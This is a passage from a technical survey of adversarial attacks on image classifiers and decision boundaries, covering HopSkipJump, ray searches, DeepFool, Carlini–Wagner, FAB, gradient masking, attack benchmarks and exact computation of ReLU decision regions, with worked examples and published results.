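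Such a walk finds a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours, but not necessarily the closest of all. In ten runs on the same image, the Boundary Attack found two clearly different changes to it of similar size. In the example network, three boundary points are local minima of the distance from (−2, 0). Two of them, (0, 2) and (0, −2), are 2.83 away, and the third, (1, 0), is 3 away. A walk with small steps stays near whichever of the three it reaches first.

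### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed proposal, although a failure also reveals on which side of the boundary a point lies. HopSkipJump, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, uses both kinds of answer to estimate the normal. Each round t has three steps:

1. Bisect between the current point and the original x* to reach a boundary point x.
2. Estimate the normal n at x from 100√t probes, and scale it to length one.
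3. Move from x along n by ‖x − x*‖/√t. If the new point has the original's label, halve the move until it doesn't.

The next round bisects again, so the new boundary point lies on the line between x* and x + ξn, where ξ is the length of the move. Starting from (1.2, 0.9) with the origin as the original, and assuming perfect estimates of the normal, the example network gives:

| Round | Boundary point | Distance from the origin | Point after the move |
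|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.75) | 1.25 | (2.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (1, 0.33) | 1.05 | (1.75, 0.33) |
| 3 | (1, 0.19) | 1.02 | (1.59, 0.19) |
| 4 | (1, 0.12) | 1.01 | |

The points approach (1, 0), the nearest boundary point. Moving away from the boundary brings the search closer to the original because it changes the angle of the line along which the search bisects. At (1, 0) that line is perpendicular to the boundary, and further moves change nothing. Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the search converges to a point where the line is perpendicular to the boundary, though this again may be only a local minimum.

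Estimating normals uses most of the queries. On CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 queries are enough for about 16 rounds, and bisection uses fewer than 300 of them. The table gives the median ℓ2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Both classifiers were ResNets.

| Test | Algorithm | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
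|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any other label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any other label | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any other label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any other label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, one chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

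Reaching one chosen class is much harder than leaving the original one. The search has to start from an image of the chosen class, which is usually far from the original image, and an arbitrary starting image can lead to a poor local minimum. After 5,000 to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found images of a chosen class about as close to the original image as those found by a gradient-based search. On ImageNet, its images were still farther away after 25,000 queries.

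Both algorithms assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same query. If (1.1, 0.6) were wrongly labelled A at the start of the bisection above, every later midpoint would be labelled B and the search would converge on 1.1 instead of the boundary. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a defence that labels an image by a vote over random nearby points, and had to stop the bisection earlier, when the interval was 0.01 of the line's length. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the algorithm to classifiers whose answers are random.

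Later searches also changed the path they follow. CGBA, a method from 2023, bisects along a semicircle instead of a line. If the boundary is flat, its nearest point to the original x* lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x* to the current boundary point, because the lines from the nearest point to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. In the example network, the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to (1, 0.75) passes through the nearest boundary point, (1, 0), so one search along it would find the point that HopSkipJump was still approaching in round 4.

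### Ray search

A ray search varies the direction θ in which it leaves the original x*, instead of moving a point along the boundary. Let g(θ) be the distance from x* to the first change of label in direction θ. The goal is to find the θ that minimizes g(θ).

In the example network, the distance g from the origin to the boundary is 1.25 in the direction (0.8, 0.6), 1 in the direction (1, 0), and infinite in the direction (−1, 0), where the ray never leaves class A. OPT, an early method of this kind, estimated how g changes by measuring it in slightly different directions. Each measurement requires a bisection, so OPT uses many queries.

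Its successor Sign-OPT checks only whether g rises or falls, which takes one query. The searcher turns the ray slightly but keeps its length. Turning (0.8, 0.6) to (0.96, 0.28) at length 1.25 gives the point (1.2, 0.35), which has the label B, so the boundary is closer in the new direction. Turning the other way, to (0.6, 0.8), gives (0.75, 1), which has the label A, so the boundary is farther away in that direction. Sign-OPT typically combines 200 such checks for each change of direction, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

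For the ℓ∞ distance, the search can work without gradient estimates. Small ℓ∞ changes that flip a label often alter every pixel by the same amount, up or down, so RayS searches only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1. It starts with all +1 and flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then smaller ones, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. From the point (0, −0.5) in the example network, the direction (1, 1) reaches the boundary at a radius of 1. Flipping the second sign reduces the radius to 0.75, so RayS keeps that flip. Flipping the first sign as well gives a direction that never reaches class B, so RayS rejects that flip.

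Flipping blocks is essential because there are 2^d directions to choose from. On CIFAR-10, a bound by Liu and colleagues implies that about 15 trillion random sign vectors are enough for a 50% chance of finding one whose cosine with the true gradient is at least 0.1. The bound is loose. For a gradient spread evenly over the pixels, a normal approximation gives about 50 million. Either number is far more than a search could realistically test. Neighbouring pixels often need the same sign, so a few large blocks can capture much of the pattern.

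RayS still runs a bisection for promising flips. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same radius. If only one changes the label there, that direction is better, and the search doesn't need its exact boundary distance. If both do, the search reduces the radius until one no longer changes the label or the search reaches its step limit.

### Searching in fewer dimensions

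The accuracy of a normal estimate depends on N/d, so a searcher can improve it by reducing d. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the HopSkipJump procedure but draws the probes from a smaller space, for example small images enlarged to full size or patterns without fine detail. For a 299-by-299 colour photograph, using enlarged 56-by-56 images as probes reduces d from 268,203 to 9,408. By the formula above, 100 probes then give an angle of about 85 degrees instead of 89, and the expected squared cosine is 28 times as large.

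This calculation measures the angle to the part of the normal that lies inside the subspace. The probes give no information about the rest of the normal. If the example network's searcher varied only x2, every probe at (1, 0.6) would move along the boundary and the estimate would be useless. Reduced subspaces work better on photographs when the normal has a larger smooth component, which depends on the classifier.

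A trained autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them, provides another subspace to search. A search that submits only reconstructed images may find no boundary point near the original image, because the original's own reconstruction already differs from it. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the difference between two reconstructions to the original image. It reports changes a sixth the size of those from earlier methods when the search had to reach a chosen class on ResNet-50.

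The reconstruction errors largely cancel, which explains the gain from this step better than an increase in search dimensions does. Khine and colleagues say that the step also doubles the possible number of search dimensions, from k to 2k for a code of k numbers, but that would require both reconstructions to vary. In their method, one is always the reconstruction of the original image, so the search for any one image still covers at most k dimensions.

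### What improved in 2025 and 2026

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) acknowledges that ray searches used to need more queries than searches along the boundary. Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap with ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT, so each change of direction also depends on earlier changes. One variant, ARS-OPT-S, draws its probes from images of 56 by 56 pixels. Another, PARS-OPT, adds directions computed from the gradients of substitute networks.

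They tested all of these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances when any other label counted as success.

| Method | Help beyond labels | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
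| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | subspace | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT | two substitute networks | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on the Swin Transformer but not on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries. Reducing the dimension helped much more, but on Inception-v4, QEBA, from 2020, still beat the newer method with the same kind of dimension reduction. PARS-OPT found the smallest distances, but it needs networks that resemble the target. In searches for a chosen class, ARS-OPT-S did better than PARS-OPT after 20,000 queries on both classifiers.

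Xu and colleagues also prove that an idealized version converges faster than Sign-OPT, assuming g is smooth and convex. A convex function has no separate local minima, but g has three in the example network when the search starts from (−2, 0), so the assumption fails even there.

These distances are not comparable with those in the HopSkipJump paper, which reports medians instead of means, for other networks and smaller photographs.

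Yuan and colleagues studied the start of the search under the ℓ∞ distance. A random direction rarely leads to a chosen target class. On ImageNet, only 0.5% of the sign directions towards images of other classes reached the target class, compared with 10.1% of those towards an image of the target class. Most directions in the second group still failed because keeping only the signs discards how much each pixel should change.

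Their method, GuidedRay, makes variants of an image of the chosen class by rotating, cropping or recolouring it, or by adding noise, and turns each variant into a sign direction. It tests each direction with one query, at a single point along the ray, and passes the first successful direction to RayS. The table shows how often each method reached the chosen class in 1,000 trials per dataset. Each pixel could change by at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1.

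| Method | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

RayS did not use an image of the chosen class, which partly explains its failure on ImageNet. GuidedRay led HopSkipJump on ImageNet by less than five percentage points after 5,000 queries, even though a change of 0.2 is a fifth of the full brightness range. Using 30 reference images instead of one helped much more, raising GuidedRay's success rate to 77.4%.

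On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries was 5.7%, and no other method that Yuan and colleagues tested on it exceeded 1.3%. This low rate doesn't show whether the boundary is farther away or just harder to find, because a failed label-only search gives no lower bound on the distance.

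## The nearest boundary point and adversarial perturbations

A label-only search such as HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With white-box access, one backward pass gives the exact gradient of the score gap, and reaching the boundary usually takes only a few steps. Finding the boundary point nearest to a given input is much harder.

### The nearest-point problem

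Let x be an input with label i, and let zₖ be the logit of class k. The nearest boundary point between classes i and j is the x′ that solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ subject to zᵢ(x′) = zⱼ(x′) and zₖ(x′) ≤ zᵢ(x′) for every other class k.

For images, every pixel must also stay within its valid range. In *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods*, Yousefzadeh (2019) poses the problem of finding the nearest boundary point separately for each rival class, so a ten-class classifier has nine such points for one image. The closest of these is the nearest boundary point overall.

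The condition on third classes matters when the rival is fixed in advance. Suppose the example network had a class C with the logit 3x1. Starting from (0.2, 0.6), A and B still tie at (1, 0.6), but C's logit there is 3 and theirs is 2. The true boundary is closer, at (0.67, 0.6), where A ties with C. Searching for the nearest tie between A and any rival avoids this mistake, because a third class must tie with A before overtaking it.

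In the original two-class network, the boundary point nearest to x = (0.2, 0.6) is (1, 0.6), at a distance of 0.8. The perturbation that reaches it, (0.8, 0), is also the smallest adversarial perturbation, up to an arbitrarily small extra step. A straight line from x to any input with a different label must contain a point where the original class ties for the largest logit, and this point is no farther from x than that input is. Any perturbation that changes the label is therefore at least as large as the distance to the nearest boundary point. A tiny step beyond that point changes the label, unless F only touches zero there. The inputs (1.01, 0.6), (1.001, 0.6) and (1.0001, 0.6) all have the label B, so there is a smallest perturbation that reaches the tie but no smallest one that changes the label. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive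 Boundary Attack*, count a tie as a success, which gives the problem a minimum.

Fawzi and colleagues note that, under the ℓ2 distance, the minimum-norm perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. This is also true of perturbations to boundary points that are only local minima of the distance, such as (0.8, 1.2), which is 0.849 away from the input (0.2, 0.6). In a ReLU network, the nearest boundary point can also be a corner, where the boundary has no single perpendicular direction. For example, the nearest boundary point to the input (2, 1.5), which has the label B, is the corner (1, 1).

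Finding the nearest boundary point is a nonconvex problem, and Croce and Hein cite a proof that it is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers. Searches on large networks therefore rely on heuristics. The distance to any boundary point they find is an upper bound on the true distance. A lower bound, such as a certified distance, requires a proof.

### Fixed-radius attacks and inversion

Many attacks fix a radius ε and look for the input within that radius that maximizes the loss, rather than for the nearest boundary point. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the original label's probability. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside it, and repeats.

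Gradient inversion, the nearest-point problem and PGD all use the gradient of the logits with respect to the input.

| Task | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | minimize the output error | none, or a range for each input |
| Nearest boundary point | minimize the distance to x | two classes tie for the largest logit |
| Fixed-radius attack | maximize the loss | distance to x at most ε |

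Finding the nearest boundary point is a case of the constrained inversion that Lu and colleagues proposed. The search minimizes the distance to x and requires the output to be a tie between classes.

At (0.2, 0.6) the gradient of F is (−1, −1), so inversion towards a tie and PGD both start along the diagonal. With an ℓ2 radius of 2, PGD ends at about (1.61, 2.01), where F is −1.63. The label has changed, but the point is far beyond the boundary. With a radius of 0.82, PGD stops at (0.78, 1.18), where F is still 0.04 and the label is still A. The label does change within that radius, at (1.02, 0.6), but PGD misses this point because the gradient leads it in a different direction.

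A fixed-radius attack tests whether the label can change within distance ε of x, but it does not locate the boundary. This is enough to test whether a classifier withstands changes of a given size. Estimating the distance from x to the boundary requires repeating the attack with different radii or bisecting the line between x and a successful adversarial example.

### DeepFool

The simplest way to aim for the nearest boundary point is to treat F as linear. For a small change r,

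F(x + r) ≈ F(x) + ∇F·r.

The right-hand side is zero when ∇F·r = −F(x). Any part of r perpendicular to the gradient adds length without changing this value, so the shortest solution has the form r = t∇F. Substituting it gives t = −F/‖∇F‖², and therefore

r = −F∇F/‖∇F‖², with length |F|/‖∇F‖.

This is the Levenberg–Marquardt step without damping. From (0.2, 0.6), where F = 1.2, it leads to (0.8, 1.2). Like gradient inversion, it misses the nearer point (1, 0.6), which lies beyond the crease.

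The formula also depends on the distance measure. Under ℓ∞, every coordinate moves by |F| divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which is 1.2/2 = 0.6. This leads to the same point, which is now the nearest boundary point because reaching the vertical segment would take an ℓ∞ change of 0.8.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the linear step repeatedly:

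1. For each rival class, compute the score gap and its gradient at the current point.
2. Choose the rival with the smallest |F|/‖∇F‖, whose boundary appears closest.
3. Take the linear step towards that boundary.
4. Repeat until the label changes.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it.

From (2, 1.5), the first step leads to (1, 1.5), across the crease in the top quarter. F is −0.5 at this point, and the label is still B. The second step leads to the boundary at (0.75, 1.25). The total perturbation has length 1.27 before the final enlargement, compared with 1.12 for the nearest boundary point. It is longer because the second step takes the shortest way from (1, 1.5) to the boundary, without regard to the distance from the original input.

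Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest perturbation. In their tests it changed the label in fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the single-step method used one step size for all images, chosen so that 90% of them changed label, and many would have changed label with a smaller step.

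### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner replace the constraint with a penalty. In the two-class case their attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + c·max(F(x + δ), 0),

where δ is the perturbation, F is the original class's logit minus the target's, and c is a weight. With more classes, F becomes the largest other logit minus the target's.

This resembles the distance penalty that Lu and colleagues rejected because it stops short of the required output, but the example network shows why this version can reach the boundary. For a move of d to the right from (0.5, 0), the objective is d² + c(1 − 2d) up to the boundary at d = 0.5. The minimum is at d = c, short of the boundary, when c is below 0.5, and exactly on the boundary for any larger c or c = 0.5. This is possible because the slope of F does not shrink as F approaches zero. The earlier penalty used ½F², whose slope does shrink, so the distance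 term always outweighed it just before the boundary.

The attack still requires choosing a good value of c. If c is too small, the search never reaches the boundary. If it is very large, the first steps follow whichever direction lowers F fastest, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of bisection with up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write the image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value.

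They also tested seven versions of the penalty on 1,000 MNIST examples. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit-based penalty and cross-entropy always succeeded, at average ℓ2 distances of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three penalties based on softmax values failed in 45% to 56% of cases. The softmax values hardly change near the original image, so c has to be enormous to start the search. The average gradient grows from 2⁻²⁰ there to 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial image, so the same c is about half a million times too large by the end.

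The ℓ∞ version required another modification because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel. Its gradient is zero for a second pixel that has changed almost as much, so the search swings back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all changes fit below it.

The table compares the average ℓ2 distances of their attack and DeepFool, with any other label counting as success.

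| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The improvement came at a price, as their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

Plain gradient descent on this objective can still end at the wrong point. From (0.2, 0.6), it moves along the diagonal, stopping short of the boundary for c below 1.2 and reaching (0.8, 1.2) for larger values. If it starts at (0.5, 0.3) with c = 0.9, it reaches (1, 0.6) instead. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the search from several random points near the original image.

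### FAB

Croce and Hein kept DeepFool's linear step but added a pull towards the original input. Their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, FAB, works as follows:

1. Linearize the score gaps at the current point and choose the rival whose flat, approximate boundary is closest.
2. Find the nearest points on this flat boundary to the current point and to the original input x, keeping all pixels within their valid range.
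3. Move to a weighted average of these two points. The weight of the second is the current point's distance to the flat boundary divided by the sum of both distances, but at most 0.1.
4. If the label has changed, save the new point if it is the closest to x so far, then go 10% of the way back to x.
5. Repeat. At the end, refine the best point along the line to x, using three forward passes.

FAB also overshoots slightly in step 3, by 5% on small images, to make sure it crosses the boundary. (The formula for the final refinement adds two score gaps in the denominator where it should subtract them. As printed, it would divide by zero for gaps of 1 and −1.)

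Without the overshoot, and with ties counted as label changes, the search from (2, 1.5) proceeds like this:

| Iteration | New point | Distance from (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.5), still labelled B | |
| 2 | (0.80, 1.20) | 1.237 |
| 3 | (0.88, 1.12) | 1.182 |
| 4 | (0.95, 1.05) | 1.143 |
| 5 | (1.004, 0.996), still labelled B | |
| 6 | (1, 0.998) | 1.119 |

DeepFool stopped at 1.27. FAB continues along the slanted line towards the corner at (1, 1), whose distance is 1.118.

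From (0.2, 0.6), however, FAB's first run also ends at (0.8, 1.2). After going back 10% of the way, the search is still in the top quarter of the plane, where the same linear approximation sends it to the same point. A random restart can again fix this. Croce and Hein choose a new starting point whose distance from x is half the shortest found so far. About 27% of such points lie in the right quarter, and from any of them the search approaches (1, 0.6).

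One run of FAB gives a distance for each image, so it shows which images change label within any radius, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each radius. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five radii, PGD with 100 starts took 31,900 seconds, while FAB took 12,093 seconds with 100 starts and 1,209 with ten. PGD could take less time if it skipped images that had already changed label within a smaller radius.

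### Distances between ships and planes

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) solved the nearest-point problem with general-purpose optimizers and compared the results with two shortcuts. They trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, which are numbers that summarize an image's brightness patterns at several scales. The network classified 84.05% of test images correctly.

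The first shortcut estimates the distance as |F|/‖∇F‖ without looking for a boundary point. Earlier studies had used it to relate boundary distances to generalization. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor that reached 20 or more for more distant images. The score gap must therefore have fallen much more slowly on the way to the boundary than expected from its slope at the image.

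The gradient was much more useful as a direction than as a way to estimate distance. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along it for the boundary, the crossing was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest boundary point they had found. On a flat boundary, a direction 19 degrees off the perpendicular would give this ratio. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. A linear estimate of the distance is therefore worth checking with a search along the same line, which takes little computation.

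Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's second comparison was with a fixed-radius attack. For one image, an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 returned an adversarial image at a distance of 0.494, although the nearest boundary point they found was 0.178 away. The directions to the two points differed by 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat, the line to the adversarial image would cross it at a distance of about 0.182. Most of the excess distance thus came from continuing past the boundary, and bisecting the line would have removed it. They observed a crossing on that line at a distance much smaller than 0.494.

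For another image, the nearest boundary point they found was 2.14 away, so they concluded that an attack with a radius of 0.5 could not succeed. A failed attack on its own would show only that the attack found no adversarial example within 0.5.

This criticism is fair when fixed-radius attacks are used to measure distances, but it applies less to minimum-norm attacks, whose objective is nearly the same as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's. They fault DeepFool for not looking for the closest boundary point. DeepFool does aim to find that point, although its stopping rule doesn't require the point it returns to be the closest. They also did not test the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was published three years before their paper.

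Their optimizers also cannot prove that a point is the nearest. They tried algorithms from three software packages and one of their own, and these almost always agreed. In fewer than 5% of images, one type of solver found a closer point than the others did. This agreement is weaker evidence when the searches start from the same place, usually the image itself. In the example network, local searches that start from (0.2, 0.6) and follow the gradient all end at (0.8, 1.2). The claim that the label does not change within 0.5 of the second image is therefore plausible but unproven.

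Yousefzadeh's own algorithm is a homotopy method. It first alters the network so that x lies on the boundary, then restores the original network in stages, starting each search from the previous solution. It also adjusts the activation functions so that the gradients neither vanish nor explode. For x = (0.2, 0.6), adding 1.2 to B's logit produces the initial tie. As the method removes this 1.2, the boundary moves away from x, and at first its slanted part is closer to x than its vertical part. A local solver that keeps following the slanted part ends at (0.8, 1.2) again.

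The homotopy method made more difference on Adult Income, a set of census records that mixes continuous and discrete features. In a test on 1,000 records, the other solvers found points at almost the same distance as the homotopy method did for nearly 60%. For most of the rest, their points were up to about 7 times as far away, and for 1.4% they found no valid boundary point. The homotopy method took about 9 seconds per record, compared with 0.33 seconds for the others.

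### Comparing minimum-norm attacks

Since the true distance is usually unknown, researchers compare attacks with one another. A common measure is robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose label the attack cannot change within a given radius. A lower value means a stronger attack. Croce and Hein averaged it over several networks, with five radii for each. The results below are for ℓ2 changes. The middle column gives each attack's largest gap, in percentage points, from the best attack on the same network and radius. PGD and FAB used 100 starts on the small images and ten on Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into a few broad classes.

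| Attack | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Largest gap to the best attack | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 91.4 | 45.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 45.1% | 65.4 | not tested |
| PGD | 44.9% | 64.8 | 31.8% |
| FAB | 35.6% | 1.6 | 33.2% |

FAB was clearly the strongest of these attacks on the small images, but PGD was slightly stronger on the photographs. For someone testing a single network, the gaps between attacks matter more than the averages. In its worst case, the Carlini–Wagner attack made a network look 65 percentage points more robust than another attack did.

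Such rankings also vary between studies. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on photographs, DeepFool's distances were two to five times those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. When Brendel and colleagues compared the two attacks, DeepFool's distances were smaller on both CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tried to remove the causes of such disagreements. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Their software counts every forward and backward pass, stops an attack that exceeds its budget, and keeps the closest adversarial image found, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

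For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found as the best known answer. It then plots each attack's robust accuracy against the radius and compares the areas under the curves. If the classifier labels all the original images correctly, the area is simply the average distance, with distances above the largest best-known one, ε₀, counted as ε₀. The score, called local optimality, is

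(ε₀ − the attack's area) / (ε₀ − the best possible area).

Suppose the best known distances for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1, 2.5 and 6. Then ε₀ is 3, the best area is 2, and the attack's area is (1 + 2.5 + 3)/3 = 2.17, which gives it a score of 0.83. Attacks are ranked by their average score over several classifiers, which helps keep the ranking from favoring attacks tuned to one network.

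Cinà and colleagues conclude that very few attacks outperform the rest. They also found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack often gave significantly different results. A published distance therefore depends on the code as well as the algorithm. A score of 1 means only that no other tested attack found a closer point. If all the tested attacks miss the same part of the boundary, as the unrestarted searches from (0.2, 0.6) do, the benchmark cannot detect the omission.

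### Masked gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients vanish or mislead a search even though the boundary is close. The search then finds no boundary point or only a distant one, so the network appears more robust than it is.

Large logits are one cause. Multiplying both logits of the example network by 100 does not change its labels or its boundary. But at (0.2, 0.6), F rises from 1.2 to 120, and the softmax value of class B falls to about 10⁻⁵². The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to this value, which rounds to zero in the common 32-bit number format. PGD then does not move and finds no label change within any radius. The linear step is unaffected, because the factor of 100 cancels in −F∇F/‖∇F‖². Croce and Hein prove that multiplying the logits by any positive number does not change FAB's result.

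They found a real case in a published defence, a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10. The table gives the network's robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the full range.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the original network | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million, larger steps | 2.5% |
| FAB on the original network | 0.3% |

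The same network can thus appear almost fully robust or almost defenceless, depending on how the search uses its gradients.

Defensive distillation had the same problem. It divides the logits by a constant, such as 100, during training and removes the division afterwards, so the network learns much larger logits to compensate. In a test by Carlini and Wagner, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% on distilled ones, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses logits instead of softmax values, always succeeded. DeepFool failed on distilled networks when it used softmax values, for the same reason as PGD. Distillation may still have had some effect, as the average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.36 with it and 0.17 without. Rescaling also does not explain every failure, since the fast gradient sign method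 remained ineffective after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the constant, and they could not say why.

Even with gradient masking, the distance to any boundary point a search finds is a valid upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, though it may be loose. A failed search does not necessarily mean that the boundary is far away. The estimate |F|/‖∇F‖ also needs checking, because where the gradient is tiny it can be huge even if the boundary is close.

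One useful check is to increase the radius until it includes inputs the network is known to label differently. A label change must then exist within the radius, so an attack that still fails to find one is not working properly. Cinà and colleagues recommend looking at a whole range of radii partly for this reason. Random restarts and label-only searches provide further checks. FAB's resistance to rescaling does not help in the left quarter of the example network, where the gradient is exactly zero. DeepFool and FAB would have to divide by zero there, and PGD would not move. Bisection from (−1, 0.3) found a boundary point 2 away, close to the true minimum distance of 1.91.

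## Computing decision regions exactly

A gradient search can miss boundary points near an input, so finding none does not prove that none exist. For a ReLU network, a proof is possible because the network is linear wherever the activation pattern is constant. An algorithm can solve a linear problem for each pattern and combine the results into the whole decision region. This takes too long for all but small networks, so larger ones need approximations, some of which still come with guarantees.

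### One activation pattern at a time

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a pattern and write the input to each ReLU, and each logit, as a linear function of the network's input.
2. Write one inequality per unit, which says that the unit's input is positive (on) or not (off), and one inequality per rival class, which says that the chosen class has the larger logit.
3. Check with a linear program whether any input satisfies all the inequalities.
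4. If so, keep the set of solutions. Go on to the next pattern.

The solutions of a list of linear inequalities form a polyhedron, called a polytope if it is bounded. A decision region is therefore a union of polyhedra, at most one for each pattern.

The table shows this computation for the example network on the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2 (area 16).

| Units on | Condition for class A | Corners of A's piece | Area of A | Area of B |
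|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 ≤ 1 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| only ReLU(x1+x2) | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| only ReLU(x1−x2) | x1 − x2 ≤ 2 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, −2), (−2, −2) | 3 | 1 |
| neither | none, as F = 2 | (0, 0), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 4 | 0 |

Class A fills 11/16 of the square, or 68.75%. It consists of four polytopes and class B of three, but these counts are a poor guide to the shapes of the regions. A's four polytopes form a single convex region, the set of points that satisfy all three conditions in the table. B's three polytopes do not form a convex region, because the points (0.5, 1.9) and (0.5, −1.9) belong to B but the point halfway between them belongs to A.

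With n units there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, though many have no solution. Adding a third hidden unit that computes ReLU(x1) would raise the number of possible patterns in the example from four to eight, but only six would occur, because x1 is always positive where the other two units are both on and never positive where both are off.

### An early version for threshold units

Melnik and Pollack (1999) computed exact regions for networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise. Between the places where a first-layer unit switches, the output of such a network is constant. Its decision boundary can therefore only run along the hyperplanes on which those units switch. (In the example network, the units switch along the diagonals, but the boundary cuts across the quarters between them.)

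The Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm takes the network's weights and the permitted range of its inputs. It projects the hyperplanes onto one another repeatedly until it has found every edge and corner where they meet. It keeps an edge or corner only if each hyperplane passing through it separates two labels somewhere nearby. It returns a list of line segments that outline the decision regions.

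In one test, a network with 80 hidden units had been trained to distinguish points inside a circle of radius 1 from points outside it. The algorithm found a roughly circular region at the origin, and further regions with the same label at least 50 units away, where there was no training data. Another network used three economic inputs to predict whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise or fall, and was right on more than 80% of its training data. It had 28 decision regions, most of them tiny, in the part of the input space that contained the data. Melnik and Pollack concluded that the network had drawn regions around scattered data points and would probably do badly on new ones.

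They trained these networks with sigmoid units but replaced them with threshold units for the analysis, so the regions are exact for a slightly different network from the one they trained. Each analysis took less than ten seconds on a 1990s PC, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and their examples had at most four.

### Working backwards from a set of outputs

Forets and Schilling's exact method starts from a set of outputs and pulls it back through the network one layer at a time. For class B in the example network, the set is the half-plane where B's logit is at least as large as A's. In terms of the two hidden values, this condition is h1 + h2 ≥ 2.

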